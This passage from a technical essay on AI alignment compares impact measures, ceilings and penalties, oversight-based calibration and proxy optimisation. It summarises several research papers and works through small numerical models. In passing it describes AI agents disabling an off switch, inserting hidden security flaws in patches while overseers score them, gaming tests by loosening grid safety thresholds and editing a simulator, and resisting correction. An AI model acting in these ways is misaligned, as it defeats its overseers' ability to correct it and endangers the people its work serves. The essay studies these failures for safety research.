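Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the situations that an agent has put out of its own reach. Let R(x; y) be the probability that the agent can get from situation x to situation y if it tries. (In another version, the number also falls with the time this takes.) If s is the actual situation and s′ the baseline, relative reachability is

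d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| possible situations y. This is the average loss of reachability, and gains do not offset losses.

Suppose a robot crosses a room that contains two vases. If it walks around them, its impact is 0. If it breaks one, it can never again reach the half of all situations in which that vase is whole, so its impact is 0.5. If it breaks both, its impact is 0.75. An older measure, which considers only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives an impact of 1 whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues designed their measure to distinguish these cases, but it does so only weakly. Breaking k vases has an impact of 1 − 1/2^k, so a robot that has broken ten is already at 0.999, and breaking ninety more adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the situations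 that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

Attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of situations. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer supply a list of auxiliary goals, which may be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could achieve on goal i if it took action a in situation s and then did its best for that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the impact of a, scaled by what the agent could achieve anyway, is

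I(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

For example, a warehouse robot that does nothing might be able to score 10, 6 and 4 on three goals. If it pushes a crate into a corner and cannot get it out, the scores it can achieve become 10, 3 and 3. The total change is 4 out of 20, an impact of 0.2. If it instead picks up a master key, the scores become 12, 9 and 5, an impact of 0.3. A ceiling of 0.25 would let the robot push the crate but not take the key. Relative reachability would give the key no impact, because taking it puts nothing out of reach.

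Turner and colleagues count gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses because designers need to be able to correct the agent. An agent can achieve nothing once it is switched off, so disabling its off switch makes it better able to pursue almost any goal. If the measure counted only losses, disabling the switch would appear harmless.

Both measures compare each action with doing nothing at that step, then project both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects. The baseline defines zero impact, and a bad choice of baseline can put even doing nothing outside the delegation set. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the designer measures change from the starting situation, the eaten dish counts as impact, which gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. If the designer instead compares with a world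 in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the belt has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken in that world.

Comparing step by step removes both incentives but assumes that doing nothing is safe. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that spilling coffee in the car then has no measured impact, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

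The two measures differ most at a ceiling of zero. Relative reachability, without the adjustment for time, still permits everything the agent can undo, while attainable utility preservation permits little besides doing nothing. Alex Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, argues that an action that changes how well an agent can pursue its own goal must also change how well it can pursue some other goal. If the list of auxiliary goals is complete, a ceiling of zero therefore amounts to no delegation.

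Early tests of these measures, in 2018 and 2019, used tiny grid worlds. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with either measure and the step-by-step baseline left the sushi alone, saved the vase and avoided wedging a box in a corner. Turner and colleagues found that attainable utility preservation gave the best outcome in all five of their worlds when the agent had a perfect model of each, and that as few as five random goals could be enough. The tests also showed how a penalty can be too strict. Reaching the target square earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. This counted as an impact of 1, so the agent never finished its task when the weight on impact was above 1.

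### What a ceiling costs

An impact ceiling caps the impact measure, so the delegation set contains every plan whose impact is at or below the limit. An impact penalty leaves every plan available but subtracts an amount proportional to impact from the system's objective. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because some tasks require irreversible changes. A rule against such changes would stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but it would also stop the robot from breaking eggs for an omelette, however much its owner wanted one. With a suitable penalty, the robot would break the eggs but walk around the vase.

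The store model shows what the designer loses by imposing a ceiling if the action now stands for the size of the change the system makes. The best change for the designer, θ, is again uniform between 0 and 1, and the system always wants a change larger by b. The figures below come from this model, not from measurements of any AI system.

With b = 0.2, the best ceiling is again 0.8. Under full discretion, the designer loses 0.040, all from overreach (changes larger than the designer wants). The ceiling reduces the loss from overreach by 0.013, to 0.027, but adds a loss of 0.003 from changes that fall short when the designer wants one above 0.8.

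This treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, but a designer may worry more about a system that does too much. Suppose that overreach counts w times as much as falling short. For a ceiling c between b and 1, the expected loss is

L(c) = wb²(c − b) + wb³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

The first term covers the cases in which the system makes the change it prefers. The second covers those in which the ceiling binds but the change is still too large, and the third those in which the ceiling makes it too small. The slope is wb² − (1 − c)², so the best ceiling is

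c = 1 − b√w.

The system never wants a change smaller than b, so its knowledge affects what it does only if the ceiling is above b. This requires

b < 1/(1 + √w).

If the bias is larger than that, the designer should fix the change at 1/(1 + √w), regardless of the system's information. The results for a bias of 0.2 are as follows.

| Weight on overreach | Best ceiling | Share of cases in which the system gets its way | Loss with the ceiling | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the best fixed action |
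|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.096 | 0.160 | 0.148 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.168 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0% | 0.213 | 0.640 | 0.213 |

When w is 9, the best ceiling is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.168. Falling short accounts for 0.072 of this, 27 times as much as under the ceiling of 0.8. The designer accepts this because full discretion would lose 0.360, more than the 0.333 lost by switching the system off and making no change. The best fixed action, a change of 0.25 every time, loses 0.188, so the system's knowledge is now worth only 0.020 to the designer. If w were 100, that knowledge would be worth nothing unless the bias were below 0.091.

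The right ceiling therefore depends on whose losses count. A developer who bears all of the loss from falling short but only a ninth of the harm from overreach will choose a ceiling of 0.8. Under that ceiling, society as a whole loses 0.243, which is more than it would lose under the fixed action.

If the system responds to a penalty exactly as written, a penalty of 0.4 per unit of change still removes the whole loss, whatever w is. But errors in the penalty cause larger losses as w rises. If the system gives its original preference ten times the expected weight, as in an earlier example, every change is 0.18 too large. With w = 9, the loss is then 0.292, compared with 0.168 under the ceiling.

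### Setting the limit with four numbers

These calculations require the designer to know the bias and the distribution of θ. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, a post by TurnTrout (2020), offers a rule that requires less. Let u be a plan's score on the system's objective, between 0 and 1, and let I be its impact. Under a ceiling of R, the system picks the highest-scoring plan with an impact of at most R. Under a penalty, it picks the plan that maximises

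u − I/R.

A small R is strict in both cases. The designer starts with a very small R and raises it until the system does something useful. A catastrophic plan with a high score may become the system's best option before a useful plan does, or so soon afterwards that the next increase in R makes it the best option.

To rule this out under a penalty, the designer needs four numbers:

- u₁, the score of the worst satisfactory plan
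- u₂, the score of the best satisfactory plan
- Iₛ, an upper limit on the impact of satisfactory plans
- I꜀, a lower limit on the impact of catastrophic plans

A plan with a higher score and a higher impact overtakes another when R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra score. The best satisfactory plan must therefore have overtaken every plan that scores below u₁ by the time R reaches

Rₛ = Iₛ/(u₂ − u₁),

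and no catastrophic plan can overtake all the satisfactory ones until R reaches

R꜀ = (I꜀ − Iₛ)/(1 − u₁).

Suppose satisfactory plans score between 0.4 and 0.7 and have an impact of at most 1, while every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. Then Rₛ is 3.3 and R꜀ is 15, a ratio of 4.5, so a designer who starts low enough and doubles R each time will try at least two values in the safe range before reaching the dangerous one. (TurnTrout calls this case "4.5-buffering", but by the post's definition the buffer is the ratio minus one, or 3.5.) If the smallest catastrophe had an impact of only 3, both thresholds would be 3.3 and the guarantee would no longer hold.

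The rule also needs a safe starting point, because the ratio doesn't show whether R = 1 is already too high. TurnTrout suggests starting from the impact of making a single paperclip. The larger assumption is that the impact measure works. TurnTrout says the measure must be easy to specify and must assign high impact to catastrophes and low impact to reasonable plans. The argument for a particular ratio between these impacts remains informal.

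The system may also ignore the penalty, as in the earlier case where training left it with other aims. TurnTrout later added a warning to the post on attainable utility that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals.

In a comment on the 2020 post, Donald Hobson objected that a penalty would allow a plan with an enormous impact if its score were even larger, and that a ceiling would be better. TurnTrout replied that scores cannot exceed 1. This answers the objection as stated. If doing nothing has no impact and scores at least 0, the system will never prefer a plan with an impact above R, so a penalty on a bounded objective also sets a ceiling on impact.

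A penalty and a ceiling can still behave differently below that level. Suppose the only alternatives to doing nothing are a reasonable plan with a score of 0.4 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophe with a score of 1 and an impact of 2. The catastrophe has a higher score per unit of impact, so as R rises under a penalty, the system switches from doing nothing to the catastrophe when R passes 2, and never chooses the reasonable plan. Any ceiling of at least 1 but below 2 makes it choose the reasonable plan. A ceiling is the better tool if catastrophes might have only slightly more impact than useful actions.

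### Adjusting the penalty from experience

The designer could instead set the penalty by watching the system fail. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tests this approach on recent language-model agents, with a penalty based on attainable utility preservation. It replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, mostly smaller language models, which score every action the agent might take. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a cautious default action. The agent maximises its own utility minus λ times this penalty.

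The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate α, and after each decision λ changes by

η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the steps. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and each success lowers it by 0.015, so nineteen successes cancel one failure. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run failure rate cannot exceed α, even if an adversary picks the situations. The proof requires that the default action never fails and that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from it. A large enough λ then leaves the agent with only the default, which is no delegation.

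In one experiment, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, using a different amount of effort for each patch. About half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The default was the patch written with the least effort. The last column below, a calculation added for comparison, gives the share of problems solved by choosing at random between the default and the most thorough patch, in proportions that produce the same rate of flaws.

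| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rate stays close to the target or below it, as the theory predicts. But the penalised agent solves only one to four more problems out of 300 than random choice, so the overseers' scores do little to separate good patches from flawed ones. The method's advantage is that it needs no advance estimate of how often the agent will misbehave. When Overman and Bayati raised the rate of misbehaviour from 20 to 80 per cent partway through, the failure rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target.

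Oversight reduced the agent's reward less in a text-based adventure game in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Without a penalty, the agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the violation rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, the violation rate fell to 6.2 per cent, but the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by always choosing the least harmful action.

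λ rises only after a failure, so the method suits mistakes that a designer can tolerate repeatedly. Overman and Bayati note that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Deriving the penalty from a later correction

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) derive a penalty on impact from the designer's plan to correct the system later, so the penalty need not be an arbitrary addition to the objective. In their model, the human knows the true objective from the start but reveals it only at a random time. Until then, the assistant knows only which objectives are possible and how likely each is. This reverses the usual delegation problem, in which the agent has the private information.

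The assistant should balance two things in the meantime: reward on the average of the possible objectives, and its ability to achieve whichever objective it will eventually learn. Suppose the human reveals the truth with probability p at each step. Let V(s) be the most the assistant could achieve from situation s once it knew the objective, averaged over the possible objectives, and let V₀ be the same quantity in a baseline situation. The assistant then acts optimally if it maximises

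average reward − [p/(1 − p)] × (V₀ − V(s)),

with future rewards discounted somewhat more heavily because the human may intervene. The second term is a side-effect penalty, and p determines its weight.

For example, suppose an assistant has two possible tasks, one in room A and one in room B. The human is equally likely to want either, and the right one is worth 10 once the assistant knows which it is. If the assistant enters room A now, it earns 2 per step until it finds out, but the door to B locks behind it, which cuts the value it can expect later from 10 to 5. Ignoring ordinary discounting, if p is 0.5, the weight is 1, so the penalty of 5 exceeds the reward of 2 and the assistant should wait outside. If p is 0.1, the weight is 1/9 and the penalty is about 0.6, so it should go in. The assistant should keep more options open when it expects a correction soon, because it gives up less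 by waiting.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues loosely interpreted the weight on impact as the designer's belief about how badly specified the objective might be. The 2022 result adds a separate reason for strictness, the expected time until correction.

The result does not justify attainable utility preservation as it stands. The derived penalty becomes a bonus when an action makes the assistant more capable, so this assistant would take the master key. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that values its own power may resist correction, but their model assumes that the human's message always gets through. They have not shown that any existing impact measure solves their problem, and they describe choosing a baseline, and deciding whether to count gains, as still more art than science. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021)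 had also found the baseline, the measure of change and the strength of the penalty hard to choose in practice.

### When harmful actions look small

A ceiling on impact is useful only if harmful plans tend to have more impact than useful ones. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives reasons to doubt that a generic measure can guarantee this. A cure for cancer has many wide effects: patients notice that they are well, hospitals lose income, and the world's population rises. The designer wants the measure to ignore these effects but count a radioactive leak during the shutdown of a power plant. People welcome the cure but not the leak, so a measure that distinguishes them might need to contain much of what people value. The purpose of measuring impact was to avoid having to specify those values.

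If a measure gives the cure an impact of 10 and the leak an impact of 1, every ceiling that permits the cure also permits the leak. The four-number rule fails too, because it works only if catastrophes have more impact than satisfactory plans. The store model doesn't have this problem, because once an action exceeds the right size, making it larger always moves it further from what the owner wants.

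The system's own search for good plans can make the ranking worse, because the more a measure restricts a system, the more the system gains by finding a plan that the measure misses. Arbital gives the example of a system that cures cancer and then causes enough other deaths to keep the death rate where it would have been. Two systems that back each other up pose a different problem. Each can calculate that the other would do the work if it stopped, and so conclude that its own impact is almost nothing, even though together they change a great deal.

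TurnTrout replies that impact should mean a change in the ability to achieve goals, rather than any change in the world. Painting cars pink would then have little impact, even though everyone notices, but filling the universe with pink cars would have an enormous impact because it leaves little room for anything else. This definition avoids the need to decide which physical changes matter, and it explains why seizing resources should count as impact even before the system does any damage with them.

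However, the formal measure uses the agent's ability to achieve goals as a stand-in for people's ability to achieve theirs. A leak that poisons a town might barely change what a software agent can do, while a cancer cure that brought the agent money and influence would change it a lot. The reply is therefore strongest for disasters in which a system takes over resources that people need. TurnTrout makes a similarly limited claim for a safe measure, that a misaligned agent would do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things".

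Arbital also suggests less ambitious uses for an imperfect measure. The operators could approve a short list of expected good effects, such as patients noticing their recovery, and have the system minimise the rest. Or they could use the measure to sort the effects of a proposed plan by size and review the largest before the system acts. If the measure overstates the impact of a useful effect, the review only wastes some of the operators' time, whereas a ceiling on impact might rule out the cure. The operators could still miss a harmful effect if the measure understates it.

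## How much optimisation to allow under an incomplete objective

An AI system's objective can leave out things that people value, just as an impact measure can. The harm then depends on how hard the system pursues the objective. In the store model, the bias was fixed at b, so an owner who removed every limit lost only b². With an incomplete objective, the bias may have no such bound. The harder the system optimises, the wider the gap between what it does and what its designer would want.

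### A proxy with two attributes out of four

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute that a human cares about. Her utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which combinations are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute i has a minimum value, mᵢ. The human can't change the world herself, so she gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with J of the attributes (J < L) and doesn't depend on the rest. The robot then moves the world towards the highest proxy score it can reach.

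Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and her utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality.

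Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. It then raises the two proxy attributes, revenue and engagement, together, lowering diversity and well-being equally.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
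| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

True utility rises while the system is correcting a shortage of revenue and engagement, and falls once it creates a shortage of the other two. Most of the damage comes at the end. At a proxy score of 14, the designer is exactly as well off as when she started, and the last 0.14 points lower her true utility by 1.9. Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

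Choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot every pair, and optimising for any of them leaves utility lower than it was at the start.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 says that if the robot's optimisation settles at some point s*, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum:

s*ₖ = mₖ for every omitted attribute k.

If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a proxy attribute and score higher. Reaching that minimum need not be a disaster, since it may be tolerable.

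Theorem 2 states when it is one. Take any level of utility u, however low, and consider the set of possible worlds that are at least that good,

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

The theorem's condition is that this set is compact for every u. A compact set is closed and bounded, so no attribute can go to an extreme without making the world either impossible or worse than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every continuous increasing proxy with fewer than L attributes, and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a number B such that optimisation lowers utility to u or below whenever mₖ is below B.

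The proof in this direction starts from the world with the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. From there, the robot can raise the score further by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a proxy attribute. The new world must be worth less than u, because no world worth at least u scores higher than the starting one. The highest proxy scores therefore all belong to worlds worth less than u.

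The outcome in the recommender example is milder than the theorem suggests. The constraint squares each attribute, so a well-being of −5 uses up as much attention as a well-being of 5. The system therefore gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero, and utility never falls below 14.1 on this path. The assumption that C rises with every attribute holds in this example only while the attributes are positive.

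A smaller example shows the unlimited case. Let revenue r and well-being w share a budget, r + w ≤ 4, and let utility be

U = 2 − e^(−r) − e^(−w).

The proxy is r alone. If the system starts with all of the budget in well-being, utility is 0.98. It peaks at 1.73 when r is 2 and returns to 0.98 when r is 4 and well-being is 0. If well-being can go no lower, optimisation stops there and the designer is no worse off than at the start. If well-being can fall to −2, utility falls to −5.4, and at −4 it is −52.6. The loss depends on how bad the neglected attribute can get, and a designer who left it out of the objective may know little about that.

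The assumption that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources is also questionable. If unhappy users leave, then below some level of well-being the system can't raise revenue by lowering it further, and an optimiser would stop there. Theorem 2 therefore applies only to values that compete with the proxy at every level. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) made a related complaint, that the results depend heavily on requiring everything to increase strictly in every attribute, and that the theorems, stated in prose, are close to restatements of their premises. That seems fair of Theorem 1, though Theorem 2 at least shows exactly which premise a critic has to reject.

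### Freezing what the proxy leaves out

The most direct remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy is the human's own utility with those attributes held at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, because the omitted attributes have not changed. Impact measures are attempts to approximate this ideal.

The guarantee may be worth very little. In the recommender example, freezing diversity and well-being at 7 limits the sum of the squares of revenue and engagement to 2. Both are already at 1, the best split, so the system does nothing. The whole gain from 16 to 20 came from shifting attention away from diversity and well-being, which had plenty of it.

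The remedy also requires the robot to hold constant things that nobody has listed. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this can be undesirable even where it is possible. If the world contains a growing tree and the proxy doesn't mention its height, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back. Holding unmentioned things constant makes sense only where the robot is the sole cause of change.

### Changing the proxy along the way

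Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the human observe the world at regular intervals and either issue a new proxy or switch the robot off. In the worst case, this alone achieves nothing. Before the next observation, the robot could slightly increase an attribute included in the proxy while destroying a vast amount of an omitted one, so the human's safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

They therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from an omitted attribute only as much as it needs to raise the ones in the proxy. The human's choice of proxy then depends on what they call the sensitivity of an attribute,

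(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility she gains per unit of resources spent on it. Theorem 3 says that if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at the moment, any efficient improvement in the proxy improves true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to where it was. If the robot is slow enough that the world cannot leave this region between two inspections, she can string such steps together and gain at each one.

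In the recommender example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one until all four attributes reach 5, when the human should switch the system off. The process can also stall early. If revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 1 and well-being is at 9.8, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, but the proxy can include only two. The robot might then raise those two at the expense of the third, so the guarantee no longer holds, and utility is only 12.8, far short of 20.

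Combining the two remedies removes this problem. At each step the human names the most and the least sensitive attributes and freezes everything else. Starting from the original position, she could first name revenue and diversity, which both go to 5 and bring utility to 18. She could then name engagement and well-being, which raises utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best possible world. Like Theorem 3, this result assumes that U and C are smooth (twice continuously differentiable), that U is concave and that C is convex. Roughly, concavity of U means that later gains in the attributes add no more utility than earlier ones, and convexity of C means that later gains use no fewer resources.

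These procedures require a lot of the human, who must know which attributes currently matter most per unit of resources, including those she has never put in an objective. The robot must also not obstruct her when she changes its instructions. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that anyone who could compute these sensitivities would already know the true utility function and could hand it over. This is slightly overstated, because she needs to know her utility only near the present situation, and people can often tell what they are short of without being able to describe an ideal world. But she will get the sensitivities wrong for the attributes she has overlooked. The same reviewer noted that the paper shows that updating is sufficient for improvement, but not that it is necessary.

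### Naming every attribute is not enough

An objective can be incomplete even when it leaves out no attributes. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosopher's study of when maximising a proxy does harm, criticises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model on this point. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth argues that a proxy may respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value.

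Cross and colleagues take up the suggestion. Their proxies rise with every attribute, as human value does, but may trade one attribute off against another at the wrong rate. They assume the attributes are bounded and consider the frontier, the set of points where no attribute can rise without another falling. Optimising some proxy of this kind drives human value to η or below if and only if human value is η or less at some point on the frontier.

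In the recommender example, the worst point on the frontier has one attribute at 10 and the rest at 0, for a true utility of 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes but gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others ends at about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 from leaving two attributes out and weighting the others correctly. Including every attribute therefore doesn't protect against bad weights, though it does guarantee that the system ends on the frontier.

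Testing the objective doesn't guarantee that optimising it is safe either. Cross and colleagues consider a world described by continuous quantities, in which the designer can ensure that the proxy is as close as she likes to human value in any share of cases short of all of them. They prove that however strict she makes this standard, some proxy meets it and still has its highest score at the worst possible outcome. To construct one, they add a very thin spike to the proxy at that outcome. They concede that this isn't a natural proxy, and that they have shown only that such failures exist and haven't estimated how often training would produce one.

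### Incompetence as a safe baseline

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to work out how much a designer would have to convey to make an objective safe. In their model, the designer ranks outcomes by a true reward between −1 and 1. She gives the system a proxy reward, which is fixed before the system learns about its environment. The system then learns exactly which outcomes each policy (a complete plan of behaviour) would produce, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist in the paper's sense, meaning that they depend only on outcomes and not on how the system brings them about.

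Two baselines define catastrophe. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences:

V₀ = max over policies π of E[true reward of π].

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The primordial value is what the designer can expect from a fully informed system that maximises a reward unrelated to her preferences. A robot like that would competently rearrange the world into a state she had no reason to want. They assume that this outcome is far worse than the robot lying on the floor, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold T between the two baselines.

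They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could write a patch, but she would also have to foresee every other such trick.

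### How many bits a safe objective needs

In the simplest version of the argument, every outcome is either safe and worth 1 or unsafe and worth 0, independently of the others, and a share q of outcomes is safe. Only a share p of outcomes will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which when she writes the objective. It is as if someone sorted all outcomes at random into 1/p groups and later revealed which one the system can reach. The system then chooses the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. For this choice to be safe with probability T, the proxy must be about that reliable in every group.

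A proxy with no information about her preferences picks a safe outcome with probability q. Raising this to T takes at least

d = T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))

bits of information per group, so the whole objective must contain at least d/p bits about what she values. In the general theorem, q becomes the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and p becomes the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome.

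Marklund and colleagues conclude that the requirement is prohibitive. A single outcome for the coding agent, such as a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and the contingency plan might have to include millions or billions of such outcomes.

The formula gives that result only for extreme inputs. Let T be 0.5. If one outcome in a million is safe and one in a million is attainable, the bound is about 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. For d to reach a terabyte, the share of safe outcomes would need nearly 5 trillion zeros after the decimal point. Such a small share is conceivable, because the share of sensible records among all possible records shrinks exponentially with their length. But sensible records also resemble each other, so a designer can describe many of them at once.

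The theorem rules that out by assuming that the system can infer nothing about one outcome's reward from another's. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into known classes. Outcomes in the same class have the same reward, and the rewards of different classes are unrelated. The bound then depends on how easily the system can reach a class. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays just as large, assuming that similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. That assumption would fail for broad classes. A capable agent could keep the lights on in almost any environment, so if "the lights stayed on" were a class, p would be close to 1. But some ways of keeping the lights on are better than others, as the loosened thresholds show. The size of the bound therefore depends on how well a system can generalise from what people have told it about their values, a question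 the paper leaves to future work.

### The right amount of pressure

The theorem that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law concerns a designer who can convey only a few bits. They now assume that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite. Let P₀ be an even mix of the best uninformed policies. Instead of letting the system maximise the proxy outright, the designer has it choose a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

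λ × (expected proxy reward) − d_KL(P‖P₀).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P departs from P₀, and λ is the pressure to optimise. At λ = 0 the system behaves like the uninformed mix P₀, and as λ grows it approaches full optimisation. The solution multiplies each policy's probability under P₀ by e^(λ × its proxy reward), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

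The theorem states that for any limit on the number of bits, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ for which the expected true reward exceeds V₀, and therefore also the threshold for catastrophe. This requires only that the policies in the uninformed mix, which look equally good in advance, sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

Suppose, for example, that the mix contains 1,000 policies. In the actual environment, 500 are worth 0.4 and score 0 on the proxy, 499 are worth 0.6 and score 1, and one is worth nothing but scores 3 because it exploits a flaw in the proxy.

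| Pressure λ | Chance of the exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.540 |
| 1.4 | 2.6% | 0.546 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.525 |
| 3 | 43.5% | 0.334 |
| 5 | 97.8% | 0.013 |

Gentle optimisation pressure mostly shifts the system from mediocre policies to decent ones, because there are many of both. Strong pressure shifts it to rare policies that exploit the proxy. The constraint limits how quickly a rare policy can become common as the pressure, λ, increases. If proxy rewards span a range R, no policy can become more than e^(λR) times as likely as it was before optimisation, which is about 20 times when λ is 1 and R is 3.

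Other constraints can do better. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from a top share of the options. Choosing from the top half of these 1,000 policies is worth 0.599, because the exploit, despite its enormous score, is no more likely to be chosen than any other policy in that half. The value falls to zero if the quantilizer chooses from the top thousandth, which contains only the exploit.

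The proof of Goldilocks' law constructs a particular proxy, the true reward scaled down plus random noise, and shows that a little pressure then helps. It doesn't show that every proxy has a safe level of pressure, how much a designer could gain, or how she would find the right λ. For a given proxy, the first small increase in λ changes the average true reward at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy reward and true reward across the policies in the mix. If the proxy's errors are systematic, so that among ordinary policies the worse ones tend to score higher, the covariance is negative and even gentle pressure does harm.

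Developers already use constraints of this kind. Marklund and colleagues mention penalties that keep a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, and stopping that training early. The pretrained model isn't an uninformed starting point, however. The central step of the proof works for any starting mix, but it shows an improvement on that mix, which is reassuring only if the mix was safe.

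The results also cover only objectives that score outcomes. An objective that scores actions directly, for example by how closely they match what a human would have done, gives a system no reason to look for extreme strategies. But it gives up much of what people hope for from very capable systems, such as a cure for cancer, because humans can't demonstrate what they haven't yet discovered. A system whose training has ended is not explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such systems behave as though they were, and whether they are safe.

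### Why the best limit differs from a cap

A cap on store size, a stopping point for the recommender and a moderate λ are all better than either full freedom or none. The owner gives the manager freedom because the manager knows the level of demand. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot has no private information that matters, and the human gives it freedom because only it can change the world. If she could observe true utility directly, she would stop the robot at the peak and lose nothing, whereas even the best cap leaves the owner with stores of the wrong size. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the system has information about the environment that the designer lacks, and the designer knows her own preferences but can pass on only a fraction of them.

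With the store, a cap that was too tight could do more harm than no cap, and with exponential demand every cap did harm. In the example with revenue and well-being, too little optimisation is the safer error. A designer who never lets the system start forgoes a gain of 0.75, but one who never stops it can lose without limit. This is a reason to stop early whenever the neglected attributes might fall a long way.

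A simple ceiling on the proxy score would not be enough. In the recommender example, the best score to stop at is 10. A system that reaches it by raising revenue and engagement together, taking no more than it needs from diversity and well-being, leaves true utility between 18 and 20. But a system could also reach 10 while reducing diversity and well-being to zero, which leaves true utility at only 10. The designer also has to know that 10 is the right ceiling. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. The models support having a limit, but one chosen without knowing where the peak lies may be far too low or far too high.

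## Delegating to an AI whose alignment is unknown

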